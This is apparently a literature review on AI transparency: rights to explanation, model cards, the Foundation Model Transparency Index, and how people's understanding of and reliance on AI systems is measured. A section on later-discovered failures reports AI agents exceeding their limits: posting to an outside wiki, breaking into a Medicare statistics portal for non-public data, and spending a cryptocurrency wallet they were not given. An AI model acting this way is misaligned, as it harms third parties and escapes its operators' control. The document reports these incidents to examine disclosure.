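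Vredenburgh's causal explanation describes the bank's rules and what tends to make people repay their loans, whereas the counterfactual explanation that the EU's highest court was willing to accept describes what would have changed one applicant's score. She sees an advantage in the causal explanation because it encourages people to become better borrowers instead of gaming the score. But the applicant might learn that people repay shorter loans more reliably without learning whether an 18-month loan would have been short enough.

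The premise about cost faces a dilemma because an explanation must be both true and intelligible for people to act on it successfully. A simple account of a complex system may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be intelligible only to experts. Writing a tailored explanation for every person would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can interpret them, much as caseworkers help people who claim welfare benefits.

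Her example is an Australian government system that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would put her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, and she would receive a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

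This example is favourable because anyone who has calculated an average can follow the rule. For a neural network, the general description may be only roughly true, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that it could give people an illusion of understanding. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to comply. She is more willing to accept rough explanations when an institution distributes benefits people compete for, such as jobs.

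### The argument from respect and consent

A different argument begins with how people should treat each other. O'Neill holds that deceivers fail to treat others as moral equals. She also thinks that informed consent matters because it shows that a transaction did not rest on deception or coercion, and not because it shows that someone chose in an especially independent way. Applied to AI, her view supports this argument:

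1. Respecting people as moral equals means not deceiving or coercing them.
2. A person's consent shows that nobody has done so, provided that she could check what she was told and was free to refuse.
3. Someone who doesn't know that a model will judge her, or that it is often wrong, has not consented to being judged in that way.
4. An organisation that relies on her consent must therefore tell her these things beforehand.

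This argument supports earlier disclosure than Vredenburgh's does. To appeal, the applicant needs reasons after a refusal, but she can consent to the use of a model only if she knows about it before she applies.

In their work on medical ethics, Neil Manson and O'Neill treat consent as an act of communication by which a person sets aside particular obligations that others have towards her, as a patient does when she allows a surgeon to operate. *Trust, accountability and transparency* (Manson and O'Neill, 2012) argues that consent fails when people can't understand the relevant information. Consent also means little when they can't refuse. If every lender in town uses the same model, a loan applicant's signature shows only that she needed a loan. The argument from consent is therefore stronger for a patient who can choose whether an AI system reads her scan than for the applicant, but the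 duty not to deceive applies in both cases.

Some philosophers think transparency is owed to society as a whole. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge governing power, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. On this view, the public is owed explanations even if a particular applicant has no interest in one.

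### A perfect model and an unreadable letter

Two imaginary cases help show what each argument requires. In one, the bank's model is never wrong about who will default, but the applicant gets no reasons. In the other, the bank sends the applicant the complete, accurate formula behind her score, but she can't follow it because it has thousands of terms.

The perfect model makes no mistaken predictions for the applicant to correct. If she had proof that it was perfect, she would not need to trust it either, because trust, as O'Neill points out, is for situations without guarantees. But she might still object to the bank's rule. The bank might count anyone who misses three payments as a defaulter, including people who fall ill for a few months and later repay everything. That rule could be unfair even if the model predicted perfectly who would miss three payments. She would also want to know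 what to change before applying again.

Vredenburgh's argument therefore still requires explanations, but the bank could give them without explaining the model's internal workings. It could state and defend its definition of default, and research on borrowers could show what helps people repay. The argument from respect requires less, because a bank deceives no one if it says openly that it uses an accurate model and doesn't know why the model produces its results, and an applicant who could go elsewhere but chooses to apply has consented.

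Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also denies that accuracy is enough. Still, the perfect model offers little support for the view that transparency has intrinsic value, because the complaints described so far all concern something the applicant could do with the reasons. To show that reasons are valuable in themselves, someone would need to identify a complaint the applicant would still have if the rules were fair and she had good advice and an honest account of how the bank decides.

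The unreadable formula gives her nothing she can use to plan or appeal unless an adviser can interpret it for her. The argument from self-advocacy therefore requires understanding, though some of that understanding can belong to an expert acting on her behalf. Consent also requires understanding, because she can't agree to terms she can't grasp. Disclosure alone satisfies only the duty not to deceive, and even then the bank's motives matter. The formula may be accurate, but the bank could have chosen it to keep her ignorant, knowing she would give up on reading it.

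A company can be honest with people by publishing accurate information about its system. But it needs some reason to believe that they or their advisers understood the information before it can claim that they have agreed to its methods or that it has enabled them to defend their interests.

### Seeing a system and knowing it

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, question whether disclosure leads to understanding. They find that many calls for transparency rest on the same reasoning, that observing a system gives people insight and that insight gives them the knowledge to govern it. One of the ten limitations they list is that people can see inside a system without understanding its behaviour. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access to the system but could not say precisely where the problem lay. Another limitation is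 that a system may change soon after disclosure, so even its full code and data describe it only at one moment.

They also argue that knowledge achieves little without power. Disclosure often works by shaming an organisation, but some organisations can tolerate it. They cite data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far resisted demands for openness. If bad practices continue after exposure, the public may simply become more cynical. The ideal of transparency also leaves individuals to find information and work out what it means.

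Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the people and institutions around it, as well as inside it. For the refused loan, this would mean asking what the model computed, who chose the approval threshold, and who can overrule the score.

Vredenburgh accepts much of the point about power. She describes the right to explanation as part of a package, because an explanation of why someone lost her benefits can't restore them if she can't appeal. She adds that an appeals process is also useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. This is a good reply to anyone who would replace explanations with appeals, but it makes an explanation's value depend on institutions that the person explaining may not control.

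In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) call transparency meaningful only if an organisation can technically produce it, it connects with people's lives, and it supports their ability to act. They draw on David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information that its audience can't use, and effective transparency, where the audience can process it. By their definition, a city that published the code of its parking-fine system but offered no way to dispute a fine would not be meaningfully transparent.

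### The decision to use a system

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks a decision needs an explanation because of its context and the harm it might do, whether a person or a machine makes it. He therefore disagrees with most ethical frameworks, which require AI systems to be explainable simply because they are AI. In his view, such a general rule would block many harmless and useful applications for no good reason.

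The "catch" in Robbins's title concerns the decisions that do need explaining. If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that the length of the loan counted against her, this helps her only if she already knows whether that is an acceptable ground for refusal. But if the bank already knows which grounds are acceptable, Robbins argues, it could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. The bank then mainly has to justify giving this decision to an opaque model, and explaining each output afterwards cannot replace that justification.

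Vredenburgh agrees with Robbins that the stakes determine what people are owed, and she treats credit as a high-stakes case. Robbins's catch, that anyone able to judge a model's reasons could write the rule themselves, is less convincing, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing a complete rule. A loan officer can see that an applicant's first name is a bad reason to refuse her without knowing how much weight to give her bank balance against the length of the loan. An explanation would let the officer reject the bad reason while the model still does the weighing. This works only if the explanation accurately reports what the model used.

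In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) likewise want to give explainability a more modest role and focus on whether decisions are justifiable. A decision can be easy to explain and still be unjustified. The Australian benefits system was easy to explain, and the explanation showed that its debt notices were often unjustified.

### Whether people ask more of machines

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They reviewed evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems of its own. When we ask a loan officer to justify a refusal, we expect her to explain her reasons and aims, not describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that we should seek similar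 explanations of algorithms, without demanding an account of a system's internal architecture.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defended a double standard of transparency for some situations, including some in automated transport. Ordinary reasons might not be enough there. If a driver says she missed a stop sign because the sun was in her eyes, other people know from their own experience what went wrong and how likely it is to happen again. If an automated car misreads a stop sign that any person would recognise, investigators learn very little from being told that the car took it for something else. They need to find the fault in the design, especially since every car with the same software may share it.

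The dispute has continued in science, where Koskinen argued that researchers who rely on an opaque AI classifier have no guarantee that it used only relevant features. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human classifiers offer no such guarantee either, because irrelevant features can influence people unconsciously. It can still be rational to trust human scientists, so rational trust can't require a full account of what happened in their minds.

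This is persuasive against anyone who demands complete transparency from machines, but it doesn't show that the bank may withhold reasons. Vredenburgh avoids the charge of a double standard, since she asks both offices and algorithms for the rules and the reasons behind them. She suggests that the requirements for algorithms could even be stricter because software tools make explanations easy to produce, but this depends on the explanations being true. People also have a practical advantage. If an officer says that she refuses all 48-month loans to applicants with low balances, her manager can hold her to that rule in the next case, whereas a summary written after a model has produced its score doesn't bind the model.

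### Whether there is a right to an explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. They consider several versions of it, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and one based on public reason, the idea that those in power should justify themselves in terms that all citizens could accept. According to a summary by MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, they reject a general right because it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

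Poor targeting is the most serious charge against the argument from self-advocacy, because that argument values explanations as a means. Half of the people the bank refuses would have repaid. A better model, or a second lender that judged applicants differently, might help more of them than clearer letters would. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* likewise recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

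Vredenburgh concedes part of this. She writes that it is sometimes better to reduce people's need for self-advocacy, for example by creating more routes to a scarce good, than to explain more. She also thinks that individual explanations matter less where banks have to use several different scoring models. But a bank that improved its model would still refuse some people who would have repaid, and they would need some way of finding out that they had grounds to challenge the decision. The critics can answer that a regulator who audits the bank might find these mistakes more reliably than the applicants could. Who is right depends partly on how much people learn from the explanations they receive, which cannot be settled by philosophical argument alone.

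## What a system's limitations are and how far developers disclose them

The argument for transparency starts from the premise that developers and deployers truthfully disclose a system's limitations. Researchers can test much of this premise by reading what developers publish, but some kinds of limitation are harder to disclose than others.

### Kinds of limitation

Suppose a company develops a tool that examines a photograph of someone's skin and reports whether a mark is likely to be cancer. The tool could have limitations of several kinds:

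- **Average error.** It is wrong about 5% of all images.
- **Uneven error.** It is wrong much more often about dark skin than about light skin.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The company trained it on sharp pictures from hospital cameras, and it does worse on blurred pictures from phones.
- **Unsuitable uses.** It can judge whether a mark looks like cancer, but a clinic should not use it to decide whether a treatment has worked.
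- **Undiscovered failures.** Perhaps it mistakes a surgeon's ink for a sign of cancer, and nobody has noticed.

A developer that runs the right tests can disclose all of these limitations except undiscovered failures, which it can't describe. It could warn people that the system may have unknown failures, but that is true of every system, so the warning doesn't help anyone choose between two systems or decide when to doubt one.

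The developer can disclose how thoroughly it looked for mistakes. Suppose it tests the tool on 1,000 typical images of one kind and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 0.3%, because a tool with that error rate would get through 1,000 images without a mistake about one time in 20. If clinics used it on a million such images a year, it could make 3,000 mistakes. This calculation assumes that the test images resemble the ones people will use. Representative test inputs are much harder to arrange for a language model, which accepts any text and may act on websites its developer has never seen.

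### A tool that is 95% accurate

Suppose the company tested its tool on 10,000 images, with these results:

| | Images | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 9,000 | 8,730 | 270 | 97% |
| Dark skin | 1,000 | 770 | 230 | 77% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

Dark skin appears in a tenth of the images used to test a mole-checking tool, but those images account for 46% of its mistakes. Whether a dark-skinned man learns this before he uses the tool at home depends on what the company that makes it publishes.

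If a developer publishes only a tool's overall accuracy of 95%, a patient with dark skin will expect about one mistake in 20, when the tool makes nearly one in four on dark skin. The overall figure is true, but it depends on the mix of people in the test. In a clinic where half the patients had dark skin, the same tool would be right about 87% of the time.

The company might instead state that accuracy may vary with skin tone. This gives him a reason to be careful, but he can't tell whether the tool does better or worse on dark skin, or by how much. The statement would also be true of a tool that correctly classified 96% of images of light skin and 94% of images of dark skin.

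If the company publishes the accuracy for each group, he learns that it is 77% for people like him. He still can't work out from that figure what kind of mistakes the tool makes, or how much a negative result lowers his chance of having cancer. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images of dark skin showed cancer, and the tool caught 50 of these cancers but raised 180 false alarms on the other 900 images. It would be right about 770 images, as in the table. If the tool then classified his mole as not cancer, the chance that it was cancer would have fallen only from 10% to about 6.5%.

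Figures for each group also cost more to produce, because the company needs enough images of dark skin with a confirmed diagnosis. With 1,000 images, the 77% figure has a margin of error of less than three percentage points, but with 50 it would be about 12 points.

### What a model card contains

Developers who disclose a model's limitations usually do so in a model card, a standard document published with the model. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019. According to *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), model cards cover a description of the model, how to use it, how it was trained and tested, its version and licence, its intended and out-of-scope uses, ethical considerations, and risks and limitations.

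Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the format. Its standard template has room for bias, risks and limitations, but these sections are optional and often underdeveloped, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. (Foundation models are large models that other developers build on, and they are open-weight if anyone can download their weights.)

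Chae and colleagues object to disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" because they leave out how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw and under what conditions the model becomes less safe. Without these details, nobody can repeat the tests or judge whether the risk matters for a particular use. Rao and colleagues reached similar conclusions by reviewing earlier research and working with 16 developers. They want a model card to present a range of risks specific to the model clearly and in order of priority, relate them to real uses, and suggest what to do about them.

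For the skin tool, a limitations section that met these standards might state that:

- the company tested the tool on 1,000 images of dark skin and it was wrong about 23% of them;
- it missed half of the cancers in those images;
- the company has not tested it on pictures from phones;
- a doctor should examine any suspicious mark on dark skin, whatever the tool reports.

Some developers could not write a section on their model's limitations even if they wanted to. Many open-weight models learn partly from text that other models wrote, or from other models' judgements of their answers. Chae and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way. Someone who builds on such a model therefore can't tell which behaviours and weaknesses it inherited from earlier models.

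### What studies of model cards found

In 2024, Liang and colleagues published an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues report that only 17% of these cards had a section on risks and limitations, rising to 39% among those for the 100 most downloaded models.

Rao and colleagues then examined a larger set of 450,000 cards from July 2024. Only 14%, or about 64,000, mentioned risks, and 96% of those had risk sections identical to ones in other cards, leaving 2,672 distinct texts. Copying can be reasonable when a model is a lightly modified version of another, but the copied text can't describe what the modification changed. About 300,000 other models on the site had no card.

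A later study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), compared ten model cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the model's training or testing. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the trending ones did. The original format includes a section for factors that affect accuracy, such as skin tone for the skin tool, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found that developers seldom describe such factors and are usually brief when they do. Ten cards are too few to give reliable percentages.

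In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 model cards and recorded whether each covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered uses outside the model's scope. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, so readers may also struggle to find what developers do disclose.

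Chae and colleagues analysed the 500 most downloaded open-weight models as of 11 January 2026 and found that 498 had a card and 376, or 75%, had fields specifically about safety. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17% from two years earlier, because Liang and colleagues had studied a much broader range of models. Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for keywords, and counted a card as covering a topic if it contained just one. Even so, only 183 of the 500 covered harmful bias by this measure, the topic that would matter most to the man with the mole.

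Among these 500 models, a model's number of downloads, a rough indication of how many people rely on it, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords its card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models contained many of the keywords, while cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

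Model cards are only part of what a company can disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores companies on their overall disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators and gives a company a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Of the indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself and its release; and 36 concern how people use it and what happens as a result.

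The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The scores apply to the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, which are now old. The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the most recent.

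Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, and only nine stayed the same. The team made some of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the ones it specifically trained the model for. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered the index for the first time and averaged less than 22 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

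There is still good evidence that some companies disclosed less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, and rose only for IBM and Writer. Stricter indicators could explain small drops, but Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

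The index is less informative about limitations because the 2025 edition merged what had been a separate group of indicators for them into a group on risks. The companies averaged 32% on that group and 40% on capabilities. The gap is wider on individual indicators. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

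None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being able to answer new ones. A published accuracy figure may therefore be too high, and outsiders cannot correct for this.

Results like these also depend heavily on what researchers count. Mamirov and colleagues had language models score the public documentation of 50 models, and gave 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluation. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results, although it tied for last in the index. A company can publish many pages of safety tests while disclosing almost nothing about its data or customers.

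### Failures that came to light later

Developers need another way to report failures that they discover after writing a model card, and in 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began to publish cases in which its agents had misbehaved. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing websites and running programs.)

On 4 September, a team of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade. The report forced OpenAI's first admission the next day, when the company acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's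 *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fall into either category.

OpenAI published six cases of AI misbehaviour on 16 September. Its new framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). By 16 October the total had reached 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found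 a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task.

Many of these failures went undiscovered for months. The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. It could not have disclosed those three in a July model card, however open it wanted to be.

The breach of an Australian government website shows how much slow detection and slow reporting can each delay disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident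 by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the inbox that the agency running Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach more than a week later.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. The breach went undiscovered for at most 54 of those days. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of it and did not tell the Australian government. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

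The 19 cases are only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so the total does not measure how often its agents misbehave. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), so the total could rise even if the agents behaved better.

### Why developers disclose little

Wan and colleagues note that good test results help companies sell a model, while publishing a risk could expose them to lawsuits from customers harmed by it. Copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Companies may also keep the details of their computing power secret because they see it as an advantage over competitors.

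Good documentation also takes a lot of work. Mamirov and colleagues point out that it requires cooperation between engineers, safety teams and communications staff, who usually work separately. Developers must choose between several competing formats, and few outsiders can check whether the result is complete. One company that declined to take part in the index told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy, and another said that it did not consider itself an AI developer.

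Wan and colleagues doubt that such pressures explain most of the differences between companies. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so they conclude that openness is largely a matter of choice. But the companies also have different incentives. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and a bank or hospital buying a model can insist on documentation, unlike someone using a chatbot at home. This may have made openness more profitable for them than for Midjourney.

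Publicity and rankings have sometimes changed what companies disclose. After the first edition of the index, the average score rose from 37 to 58 in about seven months. Companies published new information on an average of almost 17 indicators each, and several set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. Much of this improvement came about because the team had begun asking companies for reports instead of relying on public information. Still, the companies had the information and were willing to release it when asked.

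The effect did not last. Of the companies the team contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The five large companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

Exposure seems to work better when outsiders can find the evidence themselves. The posts on the German wiki left a public edit history, and OpenAI responded within a day of the researchers' report. Similarly, a hospital could test the skin tool on its own patients and publish the 77% figure whether or not the company wanted it to. Outsiders can't reconstruct a company's training data this way, and companies were still highly secretive about it in 2025, as they had been in both earlier editions of the index.

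## What it means to understand a decision and how it is measured

A developer could disclose everything it knows and still not be sure that anyone understood the disclosure. To find out, researchers have to decide what people should understand and then test whether they do.

### Three things to understand

A person can understand how a system works in general, why it gave a particular output, or when it is likely to be wrong. Three people connected with the refused loan could each understand one of these things without the other two:

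- An analyst at the bank knows that the model gives most weight to the length of the loan, especially when the applicant's balance is low. He has never seen the applicant's file, so he can't say why the model refused her, and nobody has shown him its error rates.
- The applicant learns that the model would have approved her for a 24-month loan with everything else unchanged. She doesn't know how it treats anyone else or how often it is wrong.
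- A loan officer has noticed over the years that seasonal workers whom the model approves often default. She knows when to doubt it, but she couldn't describe how it works or explain a single score.

Researchers call an account of a system's overall behaviour a global explanation and an account of one output a local explanation. People can easily draw global conclusions from a local explanation. The applicant might advise her brother to ask for a short loan too, although the length might hardly matter for someone with his savings. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) points out that the facts a model uses can interact, so the same fact may strongly affect some predictions and barely affect others.

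### Testing what people can do

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict a system's output. Chromik and colleagues used a model that estimated the risk of default from seven facts about a borrower. For each of six loan requests, participants chose the model's estimate from five ranges, such as 0–20%. In two further questions, they picked the request with the highest or lowest estimated risk out of three. Someone guessing at random would get 1.86 of the eight questions right on average.

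People may predict a model's decision correctly from common sense, since most would guess that a lending model marks borrowers down for missed payments. To find out what an explanation taught people, researchers need a comparison group that hasn't seen it, or cases in which the model does something unexpected.

Being able to say what would change an output is more useful to the applicant. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this ability using models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. One explanation was a chart showing how a person's prediction depended on two measurements. Participants had to judge whether raising that person's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would change the prediction from low risk to high. The equivalent question for the loan applicant is whether the bank would have approved a 24-month loan.

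Testing whether people can spot a system's errors requires cases in which it fails. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) manipulated some of the inputs to a system that answers questions about images, and examined whether explanations helped people diagnose the system's limitations. In such tests, someone may reject a wrong answer because she can see the right one in the picture, without understanding the system's weaknesses. A harder test would ask her to predict where the system will fail before she sees any of its answers.

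People also need to recognise when the information they have can't answer their question. Xuan and colleagues asked 200 people to judge statements about four types of explanation as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". For each type, participants saw one statement they could judge from the explanation and one they couldn't. For example, a feature-importance chart didn't show whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk, so "cannot infer" was the right response to a statement that raising body-mass index and insulin would increase that risk. Similarly, an applicant who sees "length of residence" on an American refusal notice might conclude that she should have stayed longer at her address, which may be true but can't be inferred from the notice.

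Xuan and colleagues chose simple models that they could explain with complete accuracy, so participants' mistakes couldn't come from a false explanation. An explanation of a complex model may be false, and someone could then answer every question about the explanation correctly and still be wrong about the model. Researchers can detect this only by checking the answers against the model's behaviour.

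### The feeling of understanding

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review found that questionnaires in user studies mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. The answers are opinions about a system or its explanations, and people can hold them without being able to do any of the things described above.

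Self-ratings have some value, but in Xuan and colleagues' study, participants' confidence was misleading about what the explanations left out. When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants who judged it correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When it didn't give enough information, participants who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't tell.

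Psychologists have studied a more general form of this overconfidence since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". In their procedure, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, people used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

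One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. A loan officer who uses a scoring system every day could easily make this mistake.

Researchers long assumed that people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it because the attempt shows them the gaps in their knowledge of it. Meyers and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. In their experiments, people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. A lower rating may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence. It also can't show what someone has misunderstood, so researchers need questions with right answers to find that out.

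Chromik and colleagues combined such questions with repeated self-ratings to look for the illusion in explanations of AI. They asked 107 people online to imagine lending money through a website. Participants first saw the model's risk estimates alone, then feature-importance explanations of them. They wrote down how they thought the model worked, took the prediction test and saw their results. Their average self-ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

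| After | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates alone | 4.33 |
| Seeing the explanations | 4.75 |
| Writing their own account | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 |

They answered an average of 2.66 out of eight questions correctly, only slightly better than guessing. Writing an account hardly changed the online group's ratings, but it lowered the ratings of 40 other people, who did the study under supervision, from 4.60 to 3.95. The supervised group spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with just under seven for the online group, so they may have thought harder about what they knew.

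Discouragement at a low mark may have caused some of the final drop. Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. But it shows that people who rated their understanding above the middle of the scale could predict few of the model's outputs. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, partly because people may think they know whatever they can easily look up.

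### Trust, reliance and what makes them appropriate

Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches how well it performs. For example, a dark-skinned patient who judges a mole-checking tool by its overall accuracy will trust it too much if it is less accurate on dark skin.

A person's trust in a model can match its average accuracy but still be too high or too low for most decisions. Suppose a loan officer correctly expects the bank's model to be right for 80% of applicants. In the bank's table of 1,000 applicants, the model was right for 94% of those it approved but only 50% of those it refused. The officer therefore trusts its approvals too little and its refusals far too much.

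In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that ask only for an overall rating of trust. They had people judge an AI system's assessments of skin marks one at a time, and compared these judgements with how well the system did on the cases each person saw. But participants found it hard to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or accuracy, so it is unclear exactly what such ratings measure.

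Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't trust her bank adviser but follows the advice because she has no better option. People's reports of their own reliance only roughly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such reports explained about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with an AI system's advice.

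Reliance is appropriate only when the system's advice is better than the person's own judgement, but "better" could refer to how a case turned out or to what the person had reason to expect. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the difference with two identical loan applications. The AI system predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. If reliance is judged by outcomes, the loan officer's decision to follow the advice was appropriate for one borrower and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate whenever the system is more likely than the person to be right. This standard is fairer to the loan officer, but it requires an estimate of how accurate she and the system each are on cases of that kind. Many experiments judge reliance by outcomes, which requires only the right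 answers.

### Two ratios

The simplest measure based on outcomes is how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that someone who agrees with the AI system may have reached the same answer alone. In their method, people answer a question, see the system's advice and then answer again. The researchers count only the cases in which the person and the system first disagreed and one of them was right. They then calculate two ratios:

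- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

In symbols:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

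Here *i* runs over all the cases. CA ("correct advice") is 1 if the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and 0 otherwise. CAIR ("correct AI reliance") is 1 if the person then also switched to the right answer. IA ("incorrect advice") is 1 if the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. CSR ("correct self-reliance") is 1 if the person then also kept the right answer.

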